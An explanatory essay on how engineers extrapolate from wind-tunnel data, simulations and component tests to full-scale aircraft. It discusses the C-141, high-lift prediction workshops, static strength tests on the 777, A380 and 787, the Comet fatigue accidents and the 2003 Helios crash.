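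Elsenaar explains that such a curve crosses the boundary between two flow regimes. The flow is separated at tunnel Reynolds numbers and attached in flight, so the pressures change abruptly somewhere in between. The conditions at which separation begins change in a regular way as the Reynolds number rises, so engineers should extrapolate those conditions rather than the pressures at one fixed condition.

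Cahill and Connor had followed a similar strategy. They looked for a quantity that would indicate how close the flow was to separating, and by trial and error arrived at

B = [(p₀/pₚ)√M − A] / √(1 − x)

where p₀ is the pressure far from the wing, pₚ the lowest pressure just ahead of the shock, M the Mach number, x the position of the shock as a fraction of the chord, and A a constant fitted separately for each position along the span. When they plotted the pressure at the rear edge against B, most of the measurements for a given position fell on a single curve. Raising the Reynolds number shifted this curve without changing its shape, and the shift was the same for three different wings.

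Cahill and Connor used this regularity to extrapolate from tunnel data at Reynolds numbers of 6 to 10 million to the C-141's flight value of 72 million. The predicted pressures agreed reasonably well with two sets of flight measurements. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because data from the C-141 had helped to establish the pattern. Cahill and Connor also acknowledge that they didn't fully understand why the pattern held, and they had no tunnel data to check it on the newer "supercritical" wings, whose shape was designed to weaken the shock. Their method therefore supported extrapolation for similar wings much more than for a new type.

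### Reaching flight conditions in a tunnel

A wind tunnel that matches the Reynolds number of flight makes the extrapolation unnecessary. The three practical ways to raise the Reynolds number at a given Mach number are to use a larger model, higher pressure or colder gas. Larger models need larger tunnels, which are expensive to build and run, and high pressure puts large forces on the model that bend it.

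Cold gas is denser and less viscous than warm gas, and sound travels more slowly in it, so the fan needs less power to reach a given Mach number (Wahls, 2001, *The National Transonic Facility*). In the experiment by Kilgore and colleagues, the cold run needed about a quarter of the pressure of the warm one. The force on a model at a given Mach number is proportional to the pressure, so the force also fell to about a quarter.

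NASA's National Transonic Facility, which opened in 1984, is a closed loop about 2.5 m across at the test section. Liquid nitrogen evaporates into the loop and cools the flow, typically to as low as −157°C. At that temperature and Mach 0.85, the 0.2 m model in the table would reach a Reynolds number of 38 million at less than 4 atmospheres, and the tunnel can operate at more than twice that pressure. Operators can vary temperature, pressure and fan speed independently, so they can change the Reynolds number while keeping the load on the model constant, or change the load at a constant Reynolds number to measure the effect of the model's bending. The European Transonic Windtunnel works the same way.

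The C-141 was a prominent argument for building these tunnels, but Wahls lists many other surprises. The drag of the C-5A, a larger transport, began to rise at a higher speed than predicted from tunnel tests, so the aircraft could cruise faster. Other aircraft had more drag than expected where the engines met the wing. Wahls is confident that low Reynolds numbers caused a number of these discrepancies, but tunnel walls, model supports and the quality of the air stream also cause errors, which matching the Reynolds number does not remove.

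### Why computed flow works at cruise

Engineers can also calculate the flow directly at the flight Reynolds number, usually as an average flow with a turbulence model. They split each velocity into an average and a fluctuation, u = U + u′ and w = W + w′, and then average the equations. These contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is not just the product of the averages:

average of uw = UW + average of u′w′

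The last term represents momentum that the eddies carry from one layer of air to another. The averaged equations don't determine it, so the turbulence model has to supply it, just as formulas had to supply the forces of the spring and the damper. Most such models treat the eddies as additional viscosity:

average of u′w′ ≈ −νₜ dU/dz

where z is the distance from the surface and νₜ is the eddy viscosity, which the model calculates from local variables. The most common choice in wing aerodynamics is the Spalart–Allmaras model. Its developers set its constants using simple flows, including the wake behind an object, the mixing zone between two streams and the boundary layer on a flat plate.

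At cruise, the boundary layer on a well-designed wing is thin and attached. It resembles the flat-plate layer closely enough for the turbulence model to remain valid, even if the wing has a new shape. Errors in the model also matter less, because the pressures depend mostly on the outer flow, where viscosity has little effect. When the flow separates, it forms large eddies whose effect at one point depends on what happened upstream, which a formula based on local averages represents poorly.

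Wahls reported in 2001 that calculations had already reduced the need for wind tunnel tests by giving engineers better starting designs, but that nobody was "willing to bet the company" on calculations for most separated flows. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has since organized two series of workshops in which groups use their own programs to calculate the airflow over the same aircraft shapes.

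The Drag Prediction Workshops, which began in 2001, focus on drag near the speed of sound. They use shapes that anyone can download, such as the Common Research Model, a NASA design similar to a modern airliner. *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* (Keye) summarizes the seventh workshop, held in 2022, which went beyond cruise conditions. Participants had to predict how lift and pitching change as the wing's angle increases and a shock starts to separate the flow, which is essentially the problem the C-141 had. Vanharen, Tarsia Morisco and Alauzet (2023), who took part, call this "rather challenging" for the averaged equations. For the eighth workshop, in June 2026, AIAA combined the series with one on flexible wings, because bending and air loads affect each other. The test files on NASA's *Drag Prediction Workshop Grids* page include cases on buffet, the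 shaking that occurs when a shock and the separated flow behind it become unsteady.

### The hardest case: maximum lift

A wing stalls when its angle to the air becomes so steep that separation stops the lift from increasing. The maximum lift coefficient, C_max, determines the stall speed:

V_stall = √(2W / ρSC_max)

where W is the aircraft's weight and S its wing area. Landing speeds depend on the stall speed, and so does the length of runway an aircraft needs. A 5% error in C_max changes the stall speed by about 2.5%. For takeoff and landing, aircraft raise C_max by extending slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the rear, which makes the flow much more complicated.

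The High Lift Prediction Workshops have studied such wings since 2010. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews the first four, during which the number of submitted data sets grew from 39 to 184. Averaged-equation methods did fairly well at low angles of attack but were unreliable near maximum lift.

Even when calculations predicted the right lift, they usually got the flow wrong. At the third workshop, in 2017, many calculations showed too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the fuselage, and the resulting errors in lift partly canceled. A design change that affected only one end of the wing could have upset this cancellation, so agreement on total lift was a poor reason to trust the same method on a new wing.

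Some of the disagreement between programs came from mistakes in the programs. At the same workshop, only 6 of 19 programs fully reproduced a reference solution for a simple two-dimensional flow, although all supposedly used the Spalart–Allmaras model. Five years later, all but two submissions passed a similar check, yet results for the complete wing still varied widely. Researchers have also tried turbulence models that perform better in corners and vortices, but these have typically been no more accurate for whole high-lift wings, probably because separation dominates the error. Rumsey suggests that the averaged equations may have reached a limit for separated flow that adjusting the turbulence model will not overcome.

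The main alternative is to use the reliable theory to calculate the large eddies, which depend most on the shape of the wing, and to use an uncertain model only for the small ones. The eddies very close to the surface are still too small to calculate for a whole aircraft. Wall-modeled large-eddy simulation represents them with a formula for the friction at the surface, while hybrid methods use the averaged equations inside the boundary layer and calculate large eddies outside it.

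At the fifth workshop, in August 2024, participants calculated the airflow over a version of the Common Research Model in stages, as the organizers added slats, then flaps, then engine housings. Twelve teams used wall-modeled simulation (Kiris, 2024, *WMLES Technology Focus Group Summary*). The table gives the scatter in the computed lift coefficients from the High Lift Prediction Workshop's preliminary *Committee Summary* (2024). The scatter is 2√3 times the standard deviation, which equals the full width of the range if the results are evenly spread.

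| Parts on the wing | Angle | Averaged equations | Hybrid | Wall-modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slats | Low | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Slats | Near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Slats and flaps | Low | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| Slats and flaps | Near maximum lift | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Slats, flaps and engine housings | Low | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Slats, flaps and engine housings | Near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

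For comparison, the wing without any of these parts had a computed lift coefficient of about 1.08 in another of the workshop's tests. The eddy-resolving methods' results were much closer together than those of the averaged equations near maximum lift, but farther apart at low angles with the flaps extended. Low scatter doesn't by itself mean high accuracy, but the eddy-resolving methods' flow patterns also looked more realistic past the stall, where every averaged-equation solution had false regions of separation behind the brackets that hold the slats.

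Adding the flaps made predictions worse for every type of method. About half of the wall-modeled results significantly overestimated how well the flow stayed attached to the flaps. Many also underestimated maximum lift, which the organizers linked to where the boundary layer turns turbulent. When some participants allowed the flow over the slats to remain laminar, their results came much closer to the measurements. The organizers were not sure this made the method predictive, because the participants had made the change after seeing the shortfall in lift.

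The bare wing and fuselage was one of the harder cases, though it should have been easy. With the same turbulence model, carefully checked programs and fine enough grids, averaged-equation results for lift at an angle of 11° differed by 0.004. Wall-modeled results differed by about 0.1, ten times the difference the organizers would expect between two wind tunnels. There were no measurements for this case, so the close agreement among the averaged-equation results showed only that the programs solved the same equations correctly, and other turbulence models gave different answers.

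The workshop also included a version of the C-141's problem. Participants calculated the landing wing's lift at Reynolds numbers of 5.5, 16 and 30 million. Their values disagreed so much that the organizers could draw no useful conclusion about the absolute lift. However, most programs, followed individually, showed a trend with Reynolds number similar to the one in preliminary measurements. If a program's error stays about the same as the Reynolds number rises, it largely cancels when engineers subtract one result from another, and they could then add the computed change to a tunnel measurement. The organizers warn that better measurements might undermine even this limited agreement on trends.

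### Calculation in place of flight tests

Before passengers can fly in a new airliner, its manufacturer has to show regulators that it meets the safety rules. Certification by analysis means doing some of this with calculations instead of tests. Section 25.21 of the US airworthiness standards already allows some of this for the performance and handling of large aircraft. It accepts either tests on an aircraft of the type or calculations that are based on test results and equally accurate. The European standards have an equivalent rule. For example, a manufacturer might measure the stall speed at several weights and use the formula above to calculate it for weights in between. Under this rule, a computed maximum lift for an aircraft that has never flown would not be enough by itself. Structural strength has its own rules on analysis and testing.

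NASA has set researchers the goal of predicting maximum lift as accurately as certification flight tests do, with a working target of 5% error. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a workshop NASA held in May 2025 to assess their progress. The participants agreed that wall-modeled simulation had improved substantially but was not yet suitable as a general design tool for industry, let alone as a basis for certification. That would require accurate results for real aircraft under a wide range of flight conditions. Suggested topics for further work included sideslip, ice on the wings and engine failure.

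The most important gap for extrapolation is in the test cases. Coleman and colleagues report that nobody had yet used wall-modeled simulation to predict the maximum lift of a realistic wing other than those already used to check the method. In the workshop series, groups share preliminary results for a year or more before the final comparison. This helps them learn quickly and find mistakes, but it also means the predictions are neither fully independent nor truly blind. A method that performs well on the Common Research Model after years of refinement on that shape may not perform well on a blended wing body.

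Some participants thought certification by analysis was still very far off because flight tests continue to produce aerodynamic surprises. Others were encouraged that manufacturers had begun to rely on eddy-resolving simulations to identify trends and to answer specific questions about problems that had come up in flight. For those problems, measurements from the same aircraft were available to check the answers.

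## Wing strength: from material samples to the full-scale breaking test

Engineers have to predict the air loads on a new wing and also how much load its structure can carry. They need the strength prediction years before the wing is built, because they use it to set the thickness of every part.

Regulators define limit load as the highest load expected in service, for example in a severe gust or a hard pull-up. Ultimate load is normally 1.5 times as high. *CS 25.301 Loads* and the sections that follow it, published by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), require the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. A wing can therefore pass an ultimate-load test even if the test leaves it permanently bent.

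### Calculating the strength

In flight a wing bends upward like a beam fixed at one end, which squeezes its upper skin and stretches its lower one. The part that carries most of the bending is the wing box, a long hollow box with skins above and below and vertical beams, called spars, at the front and back. Rods called stringers run along the inside of the skins to stiffen them. The stress in each skin is roughly

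σ = M / (hbt)

where M is the bending moment (the load times its distance from the fuselage), h the depth of the box, b its width and t the thickness of the skin with the stringers' metal spread evenly over it.

Suppose a net upward force of 1,000 kN acts on each wing of a mid-size airliner at limit load, on average 8 m from the fuselage. If the box is 1 m deep and 3 m wide and t is 12 mm, the stress is about 220 megapascals (MPa) at limit load and 330 MPa at ultimate load. A strong aluminum alloy withstands about 500 MPa before it deforms permanently, so by this calculation the wing is strong enough.

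Real wings taper, and they have holes, joints and cutouts. Engineers therefore use the finite-element method, which divides the structure into many small pieces and solves

Ku = f

Here f lists the loads, K the stiffness of the pieces and their connections, and u the movements that bring the forces into balance. The strains are calculated from the movements, and the stresses from the strains. The balance of forces is well-established theory. The less certain components are the material's properties, the behavior of the joints and the conditions under which each part fails.

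The stiffness of joints matters because stiffer joints carry more of the load. Suppose two fittings side by side carry 100 kN between them. A model that gives them equal stiffness predicts 50 kN in each. If one is actually three times as stiff as the other, it carries 75 kN, which is 50% more than its designer intended. The predicted total is still correct, so only a measurement at the fitting would reveal the error.

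### What each level of testing can reveal

Manufacturers test parts of increasing size, from material samples to the complete airframe. This "building-block approach" is the aircraft industry's version of the validation pyramid. *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes details such as joints, sub-components such as panels, components such as a whole wing, and full-scale structures.

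A laboratory pulls or squeezes small samples of a material until they break. Samples vary in strength, so eCFR's *Material strength properties and design values*, the US rule for helicopters, requires enough tests to set the design values statistically. The rule for airliners takes the same approach. For a part whose failure would mean the loss of the structure, engineers use a strength that about 99% of the material should exceed. A typical wing should therefore be somewhat stronger than calculated, if the rest of the calculation is right.

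**Joints and other details.** Tests on plain samples without holes miss the rise in stress around a hole, which reaches about three times the average at the edge of a round hole in a wide sheet. Reinforcement can add to this problem when it is riveted on, because the rivets need holes too. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes tests on the cabin of a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner with reinforcing frames riveted around its windows. Every crack started at a rivet hole, even though the general stress was about twice as high at the edge of the window.

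**Panels.** A thin panel can buckle under a stress that the metal itself would easily withstand. For a long flat skin between two stringers, buckling begins at about

3.6E(d/w)²

where E is the stiffness of the material (about 70,000 MPa for aluminum), d the thickness of the skin and w the distance between the stringers. In the example above, an 8 mm skin with stringers 250 mm apart would buckle at about 260 MPa, before the wing reached ultimate load. Moving the stringers to 200 mm apart raises this to about 400 MPa. The metal is the same in both cases, so tests of samples could not have revealed the difference. FlightGlobal reported a problem of this kind on the Boeing 787, whose structure consists largely of carbon fiber in plastic. Designers had narrowed the spars in the center of the wing to save weight, and testing showed that they buckled more easily than metal ones. Boeing added stiffeners.

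Tests of large sections, such as a complete wing box, show how the panels share the load and which part fails first. Boeing loaded a 787 wing box in steps to 130% of limit load, then increased the load steadily until the box broke somewhere above 150%. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing's Mark Jenks said it failed "in the location we had expected."

**The whole airframe.** Only a full-scale test includes the real connections between the large sections and the combined effect of their loads. In a failed test of the 777X, a later Boeing airliner, the combined bending of the wings and fuselage strongly compressed the keel along the bottom of the fuselage, an anonymous source told Seattle Times reporter Gates. A test of the wing alone could not have reproduced this compression because it would not have included the keel.

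Even a full-scale test covers only some of the conditions an aircraft must withstand, because ultimate load often deforms the structure permanently and manufacturers have few airframes to spare. The FAA describes a compromise in which engineers combine several load cases, each critical for a different part of the airframe. Engineers have to rely on calculation for the remaining conditions, so an important purpose of the test is to check the model.

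### When regulators accept calculation

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure* section, 14 CFR 25.307, requires manufacturers to demonstrate the strength of a large aircraft for each critical loading condition. They may rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise they must test the structure at loads high enough to verify its behavior up to ultimate load. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* aligned this wording with the European rule, CS 25.307, and the two are now almost identical.

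The rule makes trust in a calculation depend on the kind of structure, and the guidance explains how to judge that. The FAA and EASA both sort structures into three classes:

- **New structure** has significantly different materials, geometry or load paths from anything tested before. It typically needs new tests to both limit and ultimate load.
- **Similar new structure** has comparable design concepts and materials, and typically needs some additional tests.
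- **Derivative structure** is nearly identical to a tested one, including its stress levels, and earlier tests may be enough.

If an aircraft becomes heavier, for instance, and its designers thicken some parts but keep the same materials and layout, the FAA may accept a revised calculation without new tests. The comparison with the tested design covers external loads, internal stresses and strains, and the "extent of extrapolation from test stress levels". The reasoning is similar to that for the steel rod, where strain mattered more than length. In its guidance, the FAA considers finite-element models of complex modern structures reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

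### Three full-scale tests

The Boeing 777's aluminum wings broke at 154% of limit load in 1995, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. That is less than 3% above the requirement, so Boeing did not need to strengthen them. The small margin suggests that the calculation was accurate, since wings that lasted to 200% would also have passed but would have been needlessly heavy. But Boeing's description gives neither the predicted breaking load nor the part that broke first, so the size of the prediction error is unclear.

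The wing of the Airbus A380 broke in February 2006 as engineers raised the load from 145% to 150% of limit load (ATW, *Other News*, 2006). AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* placed the break between the two engine mounts, probably in the main spar, after the wing had bent more than 24 feet. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* quoted a report that Airbus's finite-element calculations had shown no margin at ultimate load. The calculation was therefore only about 3% too optimistic, but with no margin, even that small error meant the wing broke below ultimate load.

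The co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company told reporters that the company would not repeat the test and might make "minor local reinforcement", according to FlightGlobal. Airbus strengthened the wing, and regulators approved the aircraft that December. The FAA's later guidance allows for this approach by making the need for another test depend on how well engineers understand the failure and can validate their analysis. Airbus had to extrapolate only from 145% to 150%, on nearly the same structure. However, a breaking test reveals only the weakest place, so once Airbus had reinforced it, the evidence that the next-weakest place would hold at 150% came from calculation.

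The problem with the 787 was more serious. In late May 2009, engineers bent the wings of a complete test airframe, and strain gauge readings were inconsistent with the model, FlightGlobal reported. According to Aerospace Testing International, the damage was at the joint between wing and fuselage. Each wing has 17 stringers along its upper skin, and at their inner ends the layers of carbon fiber had separated and peeled away from the skin. The titanium fasteners in the joint were not transferring the load as designed, which concentrated stress at the stringer ends. Gates, in *Dreamliner deferred*, reported that the damage occurred just beyond limit load and on both sides of the joint.

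FlightGlobal's timeline also lists a test in April at 120–130% of limit load, after which Boeing considered its pre-flight static tests complete. The timeline does not explain why damage appeared in May at a seemingly lower load. The April test may have started damage that nobody noticed, or one of the reported figures may be wrong.

The wing box test had not revealed this, although the box broke where Boeing expected. One possible reason is that a test rig holds a wing differently from the center of a real aircraft, which can change how the load divides among the stringers. The general danger was already familiar from an experimental composite wing box that had failed at 125% of limit load, apparently where a stiffener ended in the upper skin.

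Boeing attributed the damage to manufacturing. In that case, the model may have described the intended joint correctly, but the factory built a different one. Insiders blamed the design, which would mean the model was wrong about the joint itself. Either way, tests of the material could not have settled whether the finished joint would hold.

Engineers cut U-shaped notches in the stringer ends to send more of the load through the titanium fittings and added new fittings at 34 stringer locations (Boeing, 2009). The airframe passed a repeat of the limit-load test on November 30, 2009, and the 787 first flew two weeks later. On March 28, 2010, Boeing loaded the wings to 150% of limit load, bending them upward by about 25 feet. It stopped there without breaking them, so the test established only a lower bound on their strength.

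### The Comet's misleading fatigue test

Passing a demanding test can give false reassurance if the specimen differs from the part in service. The Comet entered passenger service in 1952. One broke up in the air near Elba in January 1954 and another near Naples in April, killing 56 people in total. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that the first aircraft's cabin had burst because of fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal. Little of the second aircraft could be recovered, but the evidence was consistent with the same cause.

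The Comet's cabin had a working pressure, P, of 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. The rules required a test to 1⅓P, but de Havilland tested a front section of the cabin to 2P. The company and the British airworthiness authorities believed that a cabin undamaged by 2P would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, as concern about fatigue grew, de Havilland loaded the same section repeatedly. It withstood about 18,000 pressure cycles before the skin failed at the corner of a window. A cabin goes through one cycle per flight, and the company was aiming for a life of 10,000 flights, so the result seemed more than sufficient.

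The Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurized flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. Investigators then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin while bending its wings. It failed after 3,060 cycles, 1,230 of them from earlier flights.

The inquiry attributed the difference mainly to the earlier overload. Measurements on G-ALYU gave an estimated stress of 43,000 psi (about 300 MPa) at the edge of a window at pressure P. If the metal had stayed elastic, the stress at 2P would have been 86,000 psi, well above the metal's breaking strength of about 65,000 psi. Instead, the metal at the corner stretched permanently.

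A simplified calculation shows why this helped. Atkinson and colleagues list a minimum stress of about 45,000 psi for the onset of permanent stretching in this alloy. Suppose the stress at the corner could not rise above that value:

| Step | Stress at the corner (psi) |
|---|---|
| First loading, to 2P | 45,000 tension |
| Pressure released: subtract 86,000 | 41,000 compression |
| Each later cycle, at P: add 43,000 | 2,000 tension |

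When the pressure falls, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched metal. Later cycles then put little tension on the corner, whereas every flight in a new cabin puts 43,000 psi of tension on it. Because tension opens cracks, the overloaded corner lasts longer. The calculation overstates this effect because real metal hardens as it stretches.

The inquiry considered this at least a partial explanation, though it could not prove it directly. The test section also ended in a stiff bulkhead close to the windows of interest, which may have changed the stresses around them. Even nominally identical cabins differ in how long they last, and the inquiry expected the longest life to be at least nine times the shortest. That variation could explain the sixfold gap between the test section and G-ALYU, but is a less convincing explanation for the twentyfold gap between the test section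 and the Naples aircraft.

Atkinson and colleagues later tested another Comet, G-ALYR, with pressure cycles but no wing loads. The cycle counts below include earlier flights.

| Cabin | Loading | Cycles to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Front test section | Overloaded to 2P, then pressure cycles | about 18,000 |
| G-ALYR | Flights, then pressure cycles | about 6,000* |
| G-ALYU | Flights, then pressure cycles with wing loads | 3,060 |
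| Elba aircraft | Flights | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | Flights | 900 |

*The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles. Engineers repaired it at 6,042, when failure seemed imminent.

Fatigue life fell as the loading came closer to real service. Each row has only one cabin, so chance could account for part of this pattern, and Atkinson and colleagues called their data too meager for reliable analysis. They still concluded that the usual simplifications are likely to make fatigue tests overestimate an aircraft's life in service.

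De Havilland had also relied on the wrong measure of stress. Its calculated figure of 28,000 psi was an average over two or three inches of skin near the window corner, but cracking depends on the peak stress. The test section matched the aircraft in alloy, window shape and pressure cycles, but it had already been pressurized to 2P, which no Comet in service had been. British rules from 1956 required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests, according to FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

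### What a safety factor of 1.5 covers

The factor of 1.5 is an allowance for several kinds of error at once. If a wing has exactly the required strength on paper, it will survive the worst load it meets as long as

1.5(1 − s) ≥ 1 + a

where s is the fraction by which the calculation overstates its strength and a the fraction by which the real load exceeds the predicted limit load. If the load prediction is correct, the strength can be up to a third lower than calculated. If the strength is 20% too low and the load 20% too high, the two sides are equal and nothing is left.

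On the A380, s was about 3%, so the factor allowed for an error roughly ten times as large. On the 787, damage began just above limit load, so a single faulty joint had used up almost the whole allowance. The hypothetical fitting that carried 75 kN instead of 50 would have used up all of it. The 787 joint had not broken completely, but an aircraft with that joint would have had little protection against an underestimated gust.

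The factor is also the same for a familiar wing and a radically new one, unless the regulations specify otherwise. It does not increase as a design departs from tested structures, even though the likely error in a prediction usually does. The extra tests required for new structures compensate for this.

Engineers also have to apply the factor to the right kind of failure. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an introduction for people who build their own aircraft, explains that each calculated margin of safety applies to one load condition, one location and one type of failure. The margin is the stress a part can withstand, divided by the stress at ultimate load, minus one. In the earlier example, the upper skin has a margin of about +50% against permanent deformation but −22% against buckling. An engineer who overlooked buckling would wrongly conclude that the skin was strong enough.

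The factor also does not cover fatigue. The Comet's cabin had survived twice its working pressure, but engineers can learn little from one large load about how cracks will grow over thousands of smaller ones. They need a separate fatigue test for that, and Boeing ran one on a full-size 787 in addition to the static test.

Finally, the factor multiplies the external load, but stress does not always rise in proportion to that load. When a skin buckles, it passes load to its stringers, and large bending changes the air loads on the wing.

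### Replacing tests with calculation

Similarity to an earlier design can reduce the testing needed for the loads as well as for the structure. EASA normally expects manufacturers to validate the predicted loads on a new type of aircraft with measurements in flight. If the aircraft is similar in shape and size to one the same manufacturer has already measured, airflow calculations checked against wind tunnel tests may be enough. Changes that count against similarity include a large difference in size, new winglets and the manufacturer's first use of a strongly swept wing.

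EASA does not generally require flight measurements to go beyond about 80% of limit load, so engineers have to justify extrapolating the results to 100%. If the calculation disagrees with the measurements, and especially if it underpredicts the loads, EASA advises reviewing each part of the analysis instead of "applying blanket correction factors". For example, if the error varies with Mach number, engineers should check how the calculation treats Mach number. A blanket factor could make the calculation match the measurements at 80% of limit load and still be wrong at 100%.

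Researchers hope to reduce testing further by using a few experiments to calibrate a physics-based simulation and estimate its remaining error, then replacing the other tests with the simulation. The number of experiments needed depends on how completely the simulation represents the physics. Calibration can correct an inaccurate stiffness value, but it cannot reliably compensate for a failure mode that the simulation omits.

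This limits how far calculation can replace testing for a blended wing body. Its cabin is wide and flattened, so pressure bends the walls, whereas pressure mostly stretches the walls of an ordinary round fuselage. Under the FAA's definitions, this design would almost certainly count as new structure, which typically means new tests to ultimate load.

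## The Helios aircraft: a flexible wing lost in flight in 2003

The damage to the A380 and 787 test airframes began in parts that were weaker than calculated. When NASA's Helios, an experimental solar-powered aircraft, crashed in 2003, investigators found no sign that its main structure had failed before it went out of control. More tests of structural parts would not have prevented the crash, because it resulted from how the wing's bending, the air loads and the autopilot affected one another.

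### From the altitude record to the fuel cell

Helios was a flying wing, with no fuselage or tail. AeroVironment built it for NASA and flew it by remote control. The wing measured 75 m from tip to tip but only 2.4 m from front to back, and was made mainly of a carbon-fiber spar, light ribs, foam and a thin plastic skin. On August 13, 2001, Helios climbed to 96,863 feet (about 29.5 km), a record for sustained horizontal flight by a winged aircraft.

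NASA had planned a separate aircraft for a second goal, flying through the night on a fuel cell. Budget cuts in 1999 left enough money for only one airframe, so engineers had to convert the high-altitude version. They first intended to hang a fuel-cell pod about a third of the way out on each side. In late 2001, when that technology was still unreliable, they switched to a simpler system with three heavy parts. The weights below come from *Helios Prototype Vehicle Mishap*, a presentation by Del Frate, a member of the NASA project team.

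| Version | Heavy equipment | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude, flown in 2001 | None; weight spread along the wing | 719 kg |
| Long-endurance, as first planned | Two 96 kg pods | 821 kg (estimate) |
| Long-endurance, flown in 2003 | A 236 kg pod at the center and a 75 kg hydrogen tank near each tip | 1,052 kg |

When weight and lift are both spread evenly along a wing, each stretch of the wing roughly supports itself and the structure bends little. A weight W concentrated at the center has to be held up by lift from the whole wing. Half of that lift comes from each side and acts, on average, a quarter of the span b from the center, so the bending moment there is

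M = (W/2)(b/4) = Wb/8

The fuel-cell pod produces a bending moment of about 22,000 newton-meters at the center of the wing. The engineers placed the tanks far out on the wing so that their weight would hold the tips down. If the lift is evenly spread, the tanks cancel about two-fifths of that moment.

The arrangement worked on a 15-hour flight in unusually calm air on June 7, 2003, when the wing tips rose between 3 and 5 m, about as predicted. Noll, Brown and colleagues (2004) conclude in *Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap*, the report of NASA's accident board, that the flight may have given the team false confidence. An independent adviser had recommended adding the new weight in steps to see how quickly stability deteriorated, but the team declined because it lacked money and time.

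### The flight of June 26

Mountains on the Hawaiian island of Kauai block the trade winds, leaving a sheltered zone to the west with turbulent air along its edges. Helios had to climb through this zone. The 2003 version flew faster than its predecessor but climbed no more quickly, so more of its path was in the turbulence near the sea. Conditions were within the limits set for the flight, though the forecaster called the decision to fly "very marginal".

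| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:06 | Helios takes off, about an hour and a half late. |
| 10:22 and 10:24 | In turbulence, the tips rise to about 9 m (30 feet) and the nose starts to pitch up and down. Both times the wing flattens and the motion dies out. The two ground crews are busy handing over control and do not notice. |
| 10:35 | At a height of about 850 m, the wing is strongly bent again and the airspeed is varying by ±0.6 m/s. |
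| 10:35:12 | The pilot raises the set speed from 11.3 to 11.6 m/s to flatten the wing. The tips drop slightly, then rise past 9 m. |
| 10:36:03 | The airspeed is varying by ±3 m/s. |
| 10:36:23 | The pilot turns off the automatic speed control. Helios is already diving. |
| 10:36:28 | The front edge of the right wing breaks, and the skin and solar cells begin to tear off. |
| 10:37 | Helios hits the ocean. |

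Each oscillation lasted eight or nine seconds and was about twice as large as the one before. At that rate, a variation of 1 m/s grows to 16 m/s in little more than half a minute. According to Del Frate, by the end the wingtips were about 12 m up and the airspeed was close to 27 m/s. The board puts the final speed at about two and a half times the design maximum. Air loads rise with the square of the speed, so they were about six times what the designers had allowed for.

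At 10:23, strain gauges on the main spar read 103% of limit load, well above anything on earlier flights, but the engineer monitoring them did not tell the pilot until ten minutes later. The pilot also chose the wrong emergency procedure near the end, but the board concluded that nothing the pilot did after the oscillation began to grow could have saved the aircraft. Flying faster, the standard remedy, might not have helped either, because one of the board's later analyses indicated that higher speed would bend the wing more.

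### How the bending sustained itself

Turbulence lifted the wing tips, but the board found that they could stay up without it. As the wing bent, its tips twisted front edge up, which increased their lift. The autopilot also responded by raising the elevators, hinged surfaces along the wing's rear edge. Raised elevators reduce lift, but those on the outer 12 m of each side were fixed in place, so only the middle of the wing lost lift. Both effects shifted lift toward the tips and held them up after the gust had passed.

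A simplified equation shows why such feedback makes a wing both easy to disturb and slow to recover. Let d be the extra height of the tips, k the stiffness of the wing and G the force of a gust. If each meter of bending adds an upward air load a, the forces balance when

kd = G + ad

which gives

d = G / (k − a)

Without feedback, the tips would rise by G/k. The same gust lifts them twice as far if a is half of k, and ten times as far if a is nine-tenths of k. The force that pulls the wing back is also proportional to k − a, so it is weak when a is close to k. When a equals k, there is no restoring force, a condition called static divergence. One of the board's working groups suggested that this effect contributed to Helios's slow recovery.

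The bending also changed how the aircraft pitched. Pitch inertia, the resistance to pitching, is the sum of each piece's mass times the square of its distance from the pitching axis. Most of the mass is close to that axis when the wing is flat, but bending put the tips and tanks several meters above it and the fuel-cell pod below it. Over the range of bending on the last flight, the pitch inertia grew fivefold, while the air forces that restore the pitch grew much more slowly. The lift also acted further above the center of mass, so the aircraft swung like a pendulum, and the swings grew once the tips were higher than about 9 m.

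Each swing changed the airspeed and the wing's angle to the air, which changed the air loads and so the bending. The autopilot could not stop this cycle. At high bending, its corrections for pitch rate and for airspeed canceled each other, so the elevators responded only to a running total of the pitch rate.

### What the linear analysis missed

NASA (2004) concluded that the aircraft was lost because engineers could not predict, with the methods available, how much more sensitive to turbulence the new configuration was. Calculations before the flight had correctly predicted the wing's shape in smooth air and shown that pitching would become unstable if the tips rose more than about 9 m. The engineers accepted this instability because neither earlier flights nor calculations had shown the wing staying bent that far. The calculations did not show that modest turbulence could bend the wing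 that far, that it would stay bent, or that the pitching oscillation would then grow so fast.

In a linear analysis, engineers calculate the effect of a very small change from one shape, usually the aircraft's shape in steady flight. They then assume that a change ten times as large has ten times the effect, and so treat a in the equation above as a constant. Suppose that a is half of k in steady flight but rises to eight-tenths of k as the wing bends. Feedback would then multiply the effect of each additional bit of force by five on the bent wing, but the linear analysis would give a factor of only two.

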